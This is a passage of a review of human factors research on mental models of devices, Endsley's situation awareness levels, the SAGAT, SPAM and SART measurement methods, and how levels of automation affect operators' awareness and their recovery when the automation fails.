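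| Component | Expert's neighbours | Novice's neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power switch | booster | booster | 1/1 |
| Booster | power switch, main, secondary | power switch, selector | 1/4 |
| Main accumulator | booster, selector | selector, phaser bank | 1/3 |
| Secondary accumulator | booster, selector | selector, phaser bank | 1/3 |
| Selector | main, secondary, phaser bank | booster, main, secondary | 2/4 |
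| Phaser bank | selector | main, secondary | 0/3 |

C is the average of the six scores, 0.40. A simpler method is to divide the number of shared links by the number of different links. Each network has six links and they share three, so there are nine different links and the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33.

These scores are hard to interpret. This novice has put one component in the wrong place and would have no trouble firing the phasers in normal operation. Someone who knows much less might draw a map with just two links, from the power switch to the booster and from the selector to the phaser bank. Both links are correct, so this person would get a C of 0.44 and an overlap of 0.33, which is at least as good as the novice's result. It would be more informative to ask whether the main accumulator's light will be on when the power is on and the selector is in neutral. It will, but the novice would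 probably say no.

Comparing users with an expert also assumes that the expert's view of the device is the right one. In *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, the media scholar Christian Schulz makes this objection to Norman's whole scheme, which he says computer scientists almost always cite when they write about mental models. He considers the scheme lopsided because the developers produce both the conceptual model and the account of what users think, and so decide what counts as understanding. He would rather start from the "algorithmic imaginary", media researcher Taina Bucher's term for people's ideas of what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be.

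Schulz is partly right. Rouse and Morris mention air traffic controllers who thought about the distances between aircraft rather than their positions. Those controllers would score low against an expert network built around positions, even though their way of doing the job is good. Rouse and Morris also warned engineers not to assume that operators see a system as an engineer does. But Norman did say that a user's model doesn't have to be technically accurate, and that researchers have to study users to find out what they believe. And some beliefs are wrong by anyone's standard, such as a driver's belief that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle when it won't. These beliefs are best judged against how the system behaves, because the designer's account can be incomplete. A test based on Ford's owner's manual, for example, would have left out the 65 mph limit.

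### Teams

Researchers who study teams often compare the members with one another, which avoids the need for an expert. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas introduced the shared mental model in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate without having to talk. Team members who understand the task in the same way can anticipate what the others will do and need.

Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined the results of 23 studies with about 1,500 teams. They analyzed team process (such as coordinating, planning and helping one another) separately from team performance (how well the team achieved its goals). The correlations below are their estimates, corrected for unreliable measures.

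Teams whose members had more similar models had better processes (a correlation of 0.22) and better performance (0.33). The correlation with process depended on the measure. It was 0.31 in studies that used Pathfinder and 0.17 in those that used card sorting or concept maps, in which people arrange concepts or actions in a meaningful order. In studies that used questionnaires or rating scales it was −0.05, and it varied widely from study to study. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that a measure predicts how a team works together only if it captures how people's knowledge is organised. This made little difference for performance, where the correlation was 0.31 with Pathfinder and 0.32 with measures that ignored organisation.

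Researchers who used only questionnaires would have concluded that shared mental models are unrelated to teamwork. But the Pathfinder figure for process comes from only three studies with 116 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against reading much into comparisons between particular methods. They also left out studies that measured only accuracy, and two pilots with the same wrong idea about their autopilot would get a perfect score for similarity.

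### How this differs from Johnson-Laird's meaning

A person may forget Johnson-Laird's models of possibilities a minute after building them, but may hold beliefs about a device for years. People in Johnson-Laird's experiments reason correctly if they consider every possibility that the premises allow, even if the premises are false, whereas a mental model of a device is correct if the device works that way. The two lines of research developed largely apart, and none of the 91 works that Rouse and Morris cite is by Johnson-Laird.

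They are connected, though, because what people know about a device supplies the premises for their reasoning about it. Suppose you select the main accumulator, its light comes on, and you press the button, but the phasers don't fire. From what Kieras and Bovair taught the explanation group, you could reason as follows:

1. The phasers fire only if the booster, the selected accumulator and the phaser bank are all working. The fault could therefore be in any of them.
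2. The main accumulator's light comes on only if the accumulator is working and receiving power from the booster. So the booster and the accumulator are fine.
3. The fault must be in the phaser bank, and switching to the secondary accumulator won't help.

In this situation, about 80% of the explanation group tried the secondary accumulator, even though they had passed a quiz on how the system worked and had learned the correct procedure. Kieras and Bovair attribute this to people merging the malfunction procedures into a single rule, "always try the other accumulator." Norman might have predicted this, since trying it takes a few seconds and saves having to think. Some people may also have forgotten what the light meant, or remembered it and failed to draw the conclusion. Neither a quiz about the device nor a reasoning test about playing cards can distinguish between these explanations.

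Researchers sometimes cite Johnson-Laird when they introduce a questionnaire about a device. But his experiments gave people the premises to reason from, so they don't show that 20 true/false questions capture what a driver believes about cruise control, or that those beliefs affect when the driver brakes. If anything, his theory is a reason to doubt such questions, because it predicts that people go wrong by failing to think of possibilities, and an item like "May not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane" already states the possibility. A driver could correctly mark it as true and still not think of it on the road. Researchers need evidence about the questionnaire itself, such as whether people with higher scores predict the system's behaviour better or take over sooner when it fails.

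## Endsley's three levels and how they are tested, 1988 to 1998

Military aircrew introduced the term "situation awareness" (SA) to describe a problem with advanced cockpits, with no psychological theory in mind, according to the British researcher R. M. Taylor in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley (1995). A pilot who knows an aircraft thoroughly but loses track of where the enemy is lacks situation awareness. A 1982 definition covered only air combat. It described SA as the ability to envision the current and future positions of friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and threats on the ground.

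In 1988 Mica Endsley, who had been developing ways to test fighter cockpits at the aircraft maker Northrop, proposed a more general definition with three parts: "perception of the elements in the environment", "comprehension of their meaning" and "projection of their status in the near future". Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) note in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* that this definition still includes the future, as the earlier one did, but also applies beyond fighter aircraft.

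Air traffic controllers call their own SA "the picture". Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, describe what it contains at each level:

- Perception (Level 1): the controller takes in each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and heading, along with the weather and pilots' requests.
- Comprehension (Level 2): the controller puts these facts together and sees, for example, that an aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude and what this means for another one.
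- Projection (Level 3): the controller foresees that two aircraft will come too close together, and which airspace will be free for rerouting them.

A novice may perceive as much as an experienced controller but be worse at combining that information. Nobody can attend to everything equally, so controllers treat some facts as secondary for a while. Endsley and Rodgers warn that controllers still need some awareness of these facts, to notice when one becomes urgent. In one case, a controller knew that a DC-10 and an L-1011 might come into conflict, but became absorbed in other tasks and did not tell the controller who took over. One of the pilots manoeuvred at the last minute to avoid a collision, injuring 24 people.

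Endsley keeps SA separate from deciding what to do. An inexperienced controller may understand a situation perfectly but not know the right response, and experienced people may not act on what they know. In a simulator study that Amy Pritchett and colleagues describe in Garland and Endsley, airline pilots about to land overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. They were expected to abandon the landing immediately, but they often asked air traffic control or each other about it instead. Their actions alone might make them seem less aware than they were.

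### Where mental models come in

Endsley set out the theory behind her definition in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Limited attention restricts how much an operator can perceive, and limited working memory restricts comprehension and projection, because the operator has to hold new information in mind, combine it with what is already there and predict what will happen next. This is hardest for novices and for experts in unfamiliar situations.

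Operators get around these limits in several ways. They use their goals to decide what to look for, although a striking event, such as an alarm, can make them change goals. They also have schemata, organised memories of familiar kinds of situation. An operator who recognises the kind of situation does not have to analyse it from scratch, and can fill in missing details with what is normal for that kind. Finally, they have mental models of the systems they use, in Rouse and Morris's sense rather than Johnson-Laird's.

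A mental model contributes to all three levels. Suppose that a driver is using adaptive cruise control behind a slower car, and that the slower car changes lanes. If the driver has a good mental model of the system:

1. It directs attention. The driver knows that the system may have lost its target, and glances at the icon that shows whether it is tracking a vehicle.
2. It gives the cue a meaning. The icon has gone out, so the driver understands that the system now sees an empty road.
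3. It generates a projection. The driver expects the car to speed up to its stored speed.

A driver who doesn't know what the icon is for may never look at it. This driver would do badly on a Level 1 question about the icon because of poor knowledge of the system, not inattention.

### Errors at each level

Endsley also classified SA errors. The table follows the version of her taxonomy in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, with invented examples about cruise control.

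| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The information is not available | The dashboard has no tracking icon |
| 1 | It is hard to detect | Sunlight washes out the icon |
| 1 | The operator does not look | The driver is watching the navigation screen |
| 1 | The operator misperceives it | The driver mistakes the stored speed for the actual speed |
| 1 | The operator forgets it | The driver switched the system off and forgot |
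| 2 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The driver sees the icon go out but doesn't know what this means |
| 2 | The wrong mental model | The driver of a rental car interprets the icon as in the car at home |
| 2 | Too much reliance on default values | The driver assumes the system is on because it usually is |
| 3 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The driver knows the system has no target but doesn't expect it to speed up |
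| 3 | Too much reliance on current trends | The driver expects a car that is pulling away to keep doing so |

Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) used the taxonomy to classify SA errors in reports that pilots sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They found that 76% were failures of perception, which suggests that designers could prevent many errors by making information easier to notice. But pilots can report only the errors they know about, and they probably realise more easily that they missed an altitude reading than that they misjudged what would happen next. Some failures to look may also have begun with a poor mental model, as with the driver who ignores the icon.

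Perception may also matter less in other jobs. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis of air traffic controllers' operational errors, 14% of which involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% of which involved using the displayed information inappropriately. They assign misidentification to Level 1 and inappropriate use to Levels 2 and 3. However, 36% of the errors involved communication, and mishearing a pilot would also be a failure of perception.

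### Deciding what to ask

To test SA, researchers must first decide what an operator should be aware of. Endsley's method is goal-directed task analysis, which starts from the operator's goals and works down to the information each goal requires. Endsley and Rodgers used it to study controllers who handle aircraft between airports.

Endsley and Rodgers began with an existing list of the controllers' tasks and interviewed eight controllers who were working as instructors. Each interview lasted an hour and a half. They replayed one or two real incidents to help the controller remember, then asked about goals, decisions and the information behind them. In a second interview, the controller corrected the resulting breakdown. Because experts tend to generalise when they describe their own work, Endsley and Rodgers also checked the breakdowns against seven videotaped simulations. They then sent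 the full draft to all eight controllers for review.

One branch of the analysis looks like this, with the levels taken from the researchers' summary of requirements:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid conflicts |
| Subgoal | Assess the separation between aircraft |
| Question the controller must answer | Is the vertical separation large enough? |
| Level 3 requirement | Vertical distance between the aircraft further along their routes |
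| Level 2 requirement | Vertical distance between them now |
| Level 1 requirements | Each aircraft's altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent |

A researcher can turn each requirement into a test question, or query. For this branch, the researcher might ask for one aircraft's altitude, then whether two aircraft are far enough apart, then whether they will still be far enough apart in three minutes.

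The analysis covers what controllers would like to know, even if their equipment doesn't supply it. It leaves out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures. A similar analysis for drivers would include whether the car is about to brake, but not the general rule about which objects it brakes for.

### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is Endsley's procedure for asking these queries. She gives the following instructions in Garland and Endsley:

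1. Explain the queries and let the operator practise. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough.
2. Start the simulation, and freeze it at random times that the operator can't predict. Wait at least three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that the operator can build up a picture of the situation, and leave at least a minute between freezes.
3. Blank the displays and ask a random selection of the queries. Operators should guess if they aren't sure, because people also rely on experience and assumptions in real work.
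4. Restart the simulation after a fixed time, even if the operator hasn't finished.
5. Compare each answer with the true state, as recorded by the simulator. For some Level 2 and Level 3 queries, an expert with access to all the information has to judge the correct answer.
6. Mark an answer correct if it is close enough for the job, for instance within 10 mph of the true speed. A query that the operator saw but did not answer counts as wrong.
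7. For each query, compare the proportion of correct answers under the different conditions. Between 30 and 60 answers per query for each design have been enough in studies where the same people tried every design.

Random selection of the queries matters because people pay attention to what they expect to be asked about. If a researcher tests a new fuel gauge and asks only about fuel, pilots will watch the gauge and score better, but they may have stopped watching something else. Asking about everything would reveal that loss. It also avoids giving hints. If the researcher asked only about important things, a query about an aircraft the pilot hadn't noticed would suggest that the aircraft was important.

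Because SAGAT scores answers against the true state, an operator can be wrong without being at fault. Charles Billings, in the same proceedings, borrows a distinction between ideal SA, which matches the real situation perfectly; attainable SA, the best anyone could achieve with the information provided; and actual SA. If operators fall short of what is attainable, they may need better training or a clearer presentation of the information. If attainable SA falls well short of the ideal, the designer has usually failed to provide the information in a useful form. A SAGAT score alone doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

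Guessing can also distort the scores. In a plant where most readings are steady, an operator who always answers "no change" will usually be right. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø dealt with this in the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. The inventory has 105 queries, three for each of 35 quantities, such as the water level in the pressuriser. They cover how the quantity has changed, how it compares with normal and how it will develop. Collier and Follesø count correctly reported changes separately from false alarms, and use both to calculate how well operators tell real changes from steady readings.

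SACRI scores also reflected what people knew about the plant. Two operators took part in the first two studies, and the one who had done better on an earlier test of process knowledge scored higher in all six disturbances. In a third study, the scores of six research staff members largely matched the order of competence the researchers had predicted. These groups are tiny, but the results fit Endsley's theory, in which knowledge of a system supports awareness of its state.

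### Do the freezes do any harm?

Stopping a simulation to ask questions might change what the researcher is trying to measure. Endsley tested this in two experiments, reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). In one, people could still answer queries five or six minutes into a freeze without obvious forgetting. In the other, as many as three freezes of up to two minutes each in a 15-minute trial had no detectable effect on performance.

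Pilots might still behave differently because they expect a freeze. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, whose task in a simulator was to shoot down enemy aircraft and survive. Each flew 15 trials. In five, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the other ten, they knew there might be one, and half had one. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down themselves slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the differences in losses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

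Endsley concluded that SAGAT is not intrusive, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that freezes don't have a large effect on performance. With six pilots, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Performance is also an indirect measure of intrusiveness, since pilots who expect questions could look at their instruments more often and still shoot down the same number of aircraft.

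Another objection is that SAGAT depends on memory. Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at SAGAT queries about information that is normally on their screens. A controller may forget an aircraft's call sign but know exactly where to find it, which may be all the job requires.

### Asking while the task runs

The psychologist Frank Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to avoid the memory problem. The operator answers questions with the displays still visible, and the main score is how long each answer takes. Almost everyone should be able to find the right answer by looking, but people with good SA should answer faster because they already know it or know where to look.

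Durso's group tried this in a pilot study of chess, which they describe in Garland and Endsley. An expert, an intermediate player and a novice watched games and answered 18 questions per game for two of them. Some questions were about where a piece was, some about what it was attacking or defending, and some about what could happen next, such as which piece White could move to pin Black's rook. When the board stayed in view, all three players were highly accurate, but the expert answered fastest and the novice slowest. When the researchers cleared the board before asking, as in SAGAT, the players' accuracy differed most clearly on questions about the future. The intermediate player seemed to do best on questions about the current position, but this could have been due to chance.

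The study had only one player at each level, so it can't show that response time measures expertise in general. But it gave the researchers a reason to try the method on air traffic controllers, who cannot look away from their screens for long.

In the later study by Durso and colleagues, the experimenter asked each question by telephone. The ring of the landline served as the ready prompt, and controllers picked up when they were free to talk. The experimenter then read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and timed the response. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 seconds to answer.

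The prompt keeps these two times separate. Without it, a controller who was busy giving instructions would seem to have poor SA. Researchers often treat the time a controller takes to accept a question as a sign of workload, though it can also reflect the controller's priorities. The questions may also influence behaviour by drawing attention to particular aircraft. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) was still investigating this possibility.

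### Asking operators to rate themselves

Taylor introduced the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) in 1990. He had asked aircrew to compare descriptions of flight situations and used their answers to find the qualities they associated with SA. This produced ten scales, which he sorted into three groups:

- Demand on attention (D): how complex, variable and unstable the situation is.
- Supply of attention (S): how alert the operator is, how well the operator is concentrating and dividing attention, and how much mental capacity is left over.
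- Understanding (U): how much information the operator has, how good it is and how familiar the situation is.

Operators usually give each scale a rating from 1 to 7. The researcher averages the ratings within each group and combines them:

SA = U − (D − S)

If a pilot's average ratings are 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply, the score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If the situation calms down and demand falls to 2, the score rises to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7, although the pilot understands no more than before.

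Taylor intended this because, in his view, understanding largely determines SA, and spare attention lets people keep their picture of the situation up to date. Endsley objected that the formula mixes SA with workload. A busy pilot may understand the situation better than a relaxed one who has overlooked a threat. The formula also weights a point of spare attention the same as a point of understanding, but Taylor's account includes no evidence that they are worth the same. Reporting the three averages separately avoids part of the problem.

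SART is easy to administer and works in a real aircraft, where nobody can freeze the situation. Taylor reported that SART scores accounted for 30–40% of the variation in performance in one set of data. But pilots rating their own awareness can't take into account what they failed to notice, and they may base their ratings on how well the flight went.

### Twelve controllers, three measures

Durso and colleagues used all three measures with the same 12 controllers. They used each measure in a different half-hour simulation and varied which measure went with which simulation. Their version of SART was shortened to one rating each for demand, supply, understanding and SA. An expert judged the controllers' work and counted the actions still needed at the end to get every aircraft safely out of the sector. Fewer remaining actions meant the controller had been more efficient.

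For SAGAT, controllers who answered more queries about the future correctly had fewer remaining actions, as one would expect, but those who answered more queries about the present correctly had more. The four who were good only at queries about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and the two who were good only at queries about the future averaged 8. With SPAM, slower answers about the future were weakly associated with more remaining actions.

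Contrary to what one would expect, controllers who reported on SART that they understood the situation better left more to be done. Their ratings of understanding and SA were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.88. Durso and colleagues suggest that the controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding the present, and that focusing too much on the present leaves less attention for what is coming.

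If so, adding up correct answers from all three levels could hide an important difference between operators. However, each controller answered only three queries about the present and three about the future with each method, and the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold to choose scores for their analysis. The pattern needs confirmation in a larger group.

The researchers also planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, in two other simulations. Controllers noticed about half of the errors. When controllers worked alone, none of the three measures predicted how many errors they noticed. This result is disappointing if all of the methods are supposed to measure the same thing, but it is based on only four errors per controller.

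### Two cruise control displays

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measures can give conflicting results. Researchers want to compare two dashboard displays for adaptive cruise control. The plain display has an icon that lights up when the system is tracking a vehicle. The detailed display also shows which vehicle the system is tracking and whether the car is about to speed up or slow down.

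Twenty drivers try both displays in a simulator. There are three queries:

- Level 1: Is the system tracking a vehicle?
- Level 2: Is your car going slower than its stored speed because of a vehicle ahead?
- Level 3: If you do nothing, will your car brake in the next five seconds?

In the SAGAT drives, the researchers freeze the simulator three times with each display and ask all three queries at each freeze, mixed in with others about the road and traffic. This gives 60 answers to each query for each display. To find the correct answer to the Level 3 query, they let the simulation run on from the freeze without any action by the driver. In separate SPAM drives, a voice asks "Ready for a question?", the driver says yes, and timing starts when the question ends. Drivers fill in SART after another set of drives with no questions.

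| Measure | Plain display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, Level 1 correct | 51 of 60 (85%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| SAGAT, Level 2 correct | 39 of 60 (65%) | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| SAGAT, Level 3 correct | 33 of 60 (55%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| SPAM, time to say "yes" | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| SPAM, time for a correct Level 1 answer | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| SPAM, time for a correct Level 2 answer | 2.8 s | 2.2 s |
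| SPAM, time for a correct Level 3 answer | 4.1 s | 3.0 s |
| SPAM, Level 3 correct | 43 of 60 (72%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| SART, understanding | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| SART, demand | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| SART, supply | 4.6 | 4.8 |

According to SAGAT, the detailed display helps drivers understand and predict what the car is doing, but makes little difference to whether they know that it is tracking something. Guessing would give 50%, so drivers with the plain display could hardly predict braking. An overall score would be 68% for the plain display and 79% for the detailed one, but it would not show where the improvement comes from.

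The SPAM results also favour the detailed display, since drivers answered the Level 2 and Level 3 queries faster. But they took longer to accept a question, so they may have been busier. Level 3 accuracy is also worth checking, because a driver who wrongly believes that the car brakes for everything may say "yes" instantly, and the average time excludes wrong answers.

The SART scores favour the plain display:

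- Plain: 5.2 − (3.0 − 4.6) = 6.8
- Detailed: 5.6 − (4.4 − 4.8) = 6.0

Drivers said they understood the situation slightly better with the detailed display but also found it more demanding, and the SART formula subtracts demand. A carmaker would therefore choose the plain display if it looked only at the overall SART score, but the detailed one if it used SAGAT.

Individual answers could also help explain why a driver was wrong. Suppose one freeze comes just after the vehicle ahead has changed lanes, revealing a stationary car that the system will ignore. A driver who thinks the system is still tracking a vehicle has missed the change. If the driver correctly answers that it is tracking nothing but still expects the system to brake, the driver probably has the wrong mental model.

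## What the tests showed about handing tasks to machines, 1995 to 2025

Bainbridge argued that people who watch a machine do their job lose the up-to-date understanding of the situation they would need to take the job back. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for cases where an operator who has been watching automation takes over slowly or badly when it fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not realise anything was wrong until the autopilot stopped compensating. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

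An incident like this can't show whether the autopilot reduced the pilot's awareness or whether a pilot flying by hand would also have missed the problem. Researchers could use SAGAT to compare the awareness of people doing the same task with different amounts of automation.

### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment of this kind in 1995. People made navigation decisions for a car journey, with or without an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. Endsley and Kiris had used a similar task in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (1993). In one scenario from that earlier work, the driver is running late, can afford only four gallons of fuel and has to choose between a freeway, a two-lane highway and a one-lane road. The screen shows each route's fuel use, travel time and the probability the expert system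 assigns to it. The system assigns 63% to a route that takes two and a half hours and 3.2 gallons, because the fastest route would use too much fuel.

The 1995 experiment compared five levels of control:

- The person decides without help.
- The expert system recommends a route and the person decides.
- The expert system chooses a route and acts if the person agrees.
- The expert system acts unless the person vetoes its choice.
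- The expert system acts alone.

People who had help from an expert system scored lower on Level 2 questions, about what the information meant, than people who decided for themselves. Their scores on Level 1 questions, about the basic facts, were no lower. When the expert system failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

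Endsley and Kiris considered whether automation might reduce SA because people stop paying attention, trust the system too much, get different feedback, or shift from active to passive processing of information. They thought the shift to passive processing was the most likely reason. Someone choosing a route has to work out what 3.2 gallons means for the journey, but someone checking a recommendation can read the number without doing so. The unchanged Level 1 scores support this explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention should have missed some of the facts too. But it is still an interpretation of the scores, and the task gave people little to do except decide.

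### Ten ways to share a task

If making decisions keeps people aware of the situation, designers should automate other parts of the task. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They gave each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels of automation.

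Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate all of them, so the students had to plan. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two had three SAGAT freezes each. The table gives the results Kaber and Endsley describe for five of the ten levels.

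| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action Support | Person | Person | Both | Many more boxes dealt with than at level 1 |
| 3. Batch Processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many more boxes dealt with than at level 1, but poor recovery from failures |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and good comprehension, but poor recovery |
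| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good comprehension |

While the computer was working, the students benefited most from having it carry out their decisions. They recovered worst from its failures at levels 3 and 8, where boxes went into a queue for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought this was because a student planning future moves can ignore what is happening now, including a failure.

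The situation awareness results were almost the opposite of those in the navigation experiment. Only comprehension differed between levels of automation, and it was better when the computer did or shared the selecting, even under full automation. Students also reported a lower workload when the computer took over selection. Kaber and Endsley suggested that students who made all the choices themselves had too little time to take in the boxes. The two experiments are compatible if automation improves comprehension for overloaded people and reduces it for people who have time to think, but neither tested this.

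At level 8, the students understood the task relatively well but still recovered badly from failures. The comprehension questions were about which boxes mattered most and which the students had dealt with. A student could answer these correctly without noticing that the computer had stopped working. The researchers measured situation awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they couldn't check what a student knew at the moment of a failure.

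### Stages and levels

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more general scheme in 2000. It divides automation into four stages, which match the steps a person would go through. In a car they might look like this:

1. Information acquisition: the car highlights the vehicle ahead on a display.
2. Information analysis: it works out that the gap is closing too fast.
3. Decision and action selection: it tells the driver to brake.
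4. Action implementation: it brakes.

Each stage can have a low or high level of automation. At stage 3, for example, a machine might list several options, recommend one, or choose one and go ahead unless the person objects. A system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level at the same stage or also automates a later stage. The scheme has no rule for comparing a system that does a lot at an early stage with one that does a little at a late stage.

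In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, used this idea to combine 18 experiments. They expected that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks:

1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom.
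2. They ranked the same conditions by each outcome, such as performance or SA. Conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.
3. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks that runs from −1 to +1.
4. They averaged tau across the experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. The more automated condition is better in two of the three pairs of conditions, and the third pair is tied. Tau is 2 divided by the square root of 3 × 2, or 0.82.

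| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages all point in the expected direction, but the evidence is much stronger for routine performance than for the other measures. SA fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's. The average effect is only just significant. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the machine, as signs of poor SA, so it is hard to use their result as evidence that poor SA causes such errors.

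They also seem to have coded one result backwards. They list Endsley and Kaber's experiment as showing that workload rose with automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer made the choices. Reversing this value would change the average for workload from −0.24 to about −0.38, which would strengthen their conclusion.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the biggest risk came from moving from stage 2 to stage 3, when the machine starts choosing what to do. In the car, this is the step from warning that the gap is closing to telling the driver to brake. For the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. It is plausible that people lose track of the situation when they stop choosing what to do, and this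 fits the navigation experiment, but two experiments are not enough to establish where the boundary lies.

### Students and experts

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum": as a system does more and becomes more reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubted that this applied to the people whose jobs matter most. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at those four, which tested airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel. They added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale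 simulator with four levels of automated procedures.

The results were inconsistent. Routine performance improved with more automation among the pilots, worsened in one of the military groups, and did not change significantly in the other three experiments. Four of the five experiments measured SA. Three of those found no effect, and in the fourth, Jamieson and Skraaning's own, SA rose with automation. Adding that experiment to the 11 in the meta-analysis would change the average tau for SA from −0.29 to about −0.19, which is no longer significantly different from zero.

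This is a serious problem for the claim that automation generally reduces SA, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when automation fails. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested a return to manual work, and it found no effect. Experiments with experts are also often small, and the ranking method treats every non-significant difference as no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

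Their paper replied to one by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, who had himself become critical of this research. Kaber agreed that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, that researchers should use more realistic tasks, and that people's responses to automation depend on things like trust and teamwork as well as on how they process information. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's paper also criticizes the levels for not identifying who is responsible for the outcome. But Kaber wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them, because they are convenient for designers and there was nothing better to replace them with.

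Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model is not convenient if its predictions are wrong, and that researchers don't need a replacement before they abandon a theory. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had defined cockpit automation as a simple scale of levels. Pilots can combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways, and several of the airlines decided that no such scale existed and told their pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation.

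Kaber's strongest point is that designers have to divide the work between people and machines somehow. But he doesn't show that finer levels of automation would predict any better. The results so far are inconsistent, which is a reason to test a design with the people who will actually operate it, including when the automation fails.

### Cars

An advantage of research on cars is that ordinary drivers are the real operators. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, reviewed experiments that compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control or with systems that also steer, which they called highly automated driving. Drivers rated their workload at 44% of the maximum for manual driving, 39% with cruise control and 23% with highly automated driving. Compared with manual driving, they completed 12% more tasks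 on a screen inside the car with cruise control and 161% more with highly automated driving.

De Winter and colleagues concluded that automation can improve SA if drivers have a reason to watch the road, and reduces it if they do something else. In one simulator study, drivers with cruise control answered 83% of SAGAT questions correctly, compared with 68% for manual drivers, and drivers with cruise control also did better in a follow-up study. In a military study, drivers told to look out for barrels, cones and other objects spotted 47% of them when the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. But in a study that gave drivers tasks such as reading a map, they were less likely to notice a police car or a sheep at the side of the road when the car drove itself.

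When free to choose, many drivers of automated cars turn to activities other than driving. In a simulator study, drivers used a DVD player for about a third of the time in a highly automated car, compared with 4% with cruise control and 3% when driving manually. On a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, although the researchers had told them the steering might fail.

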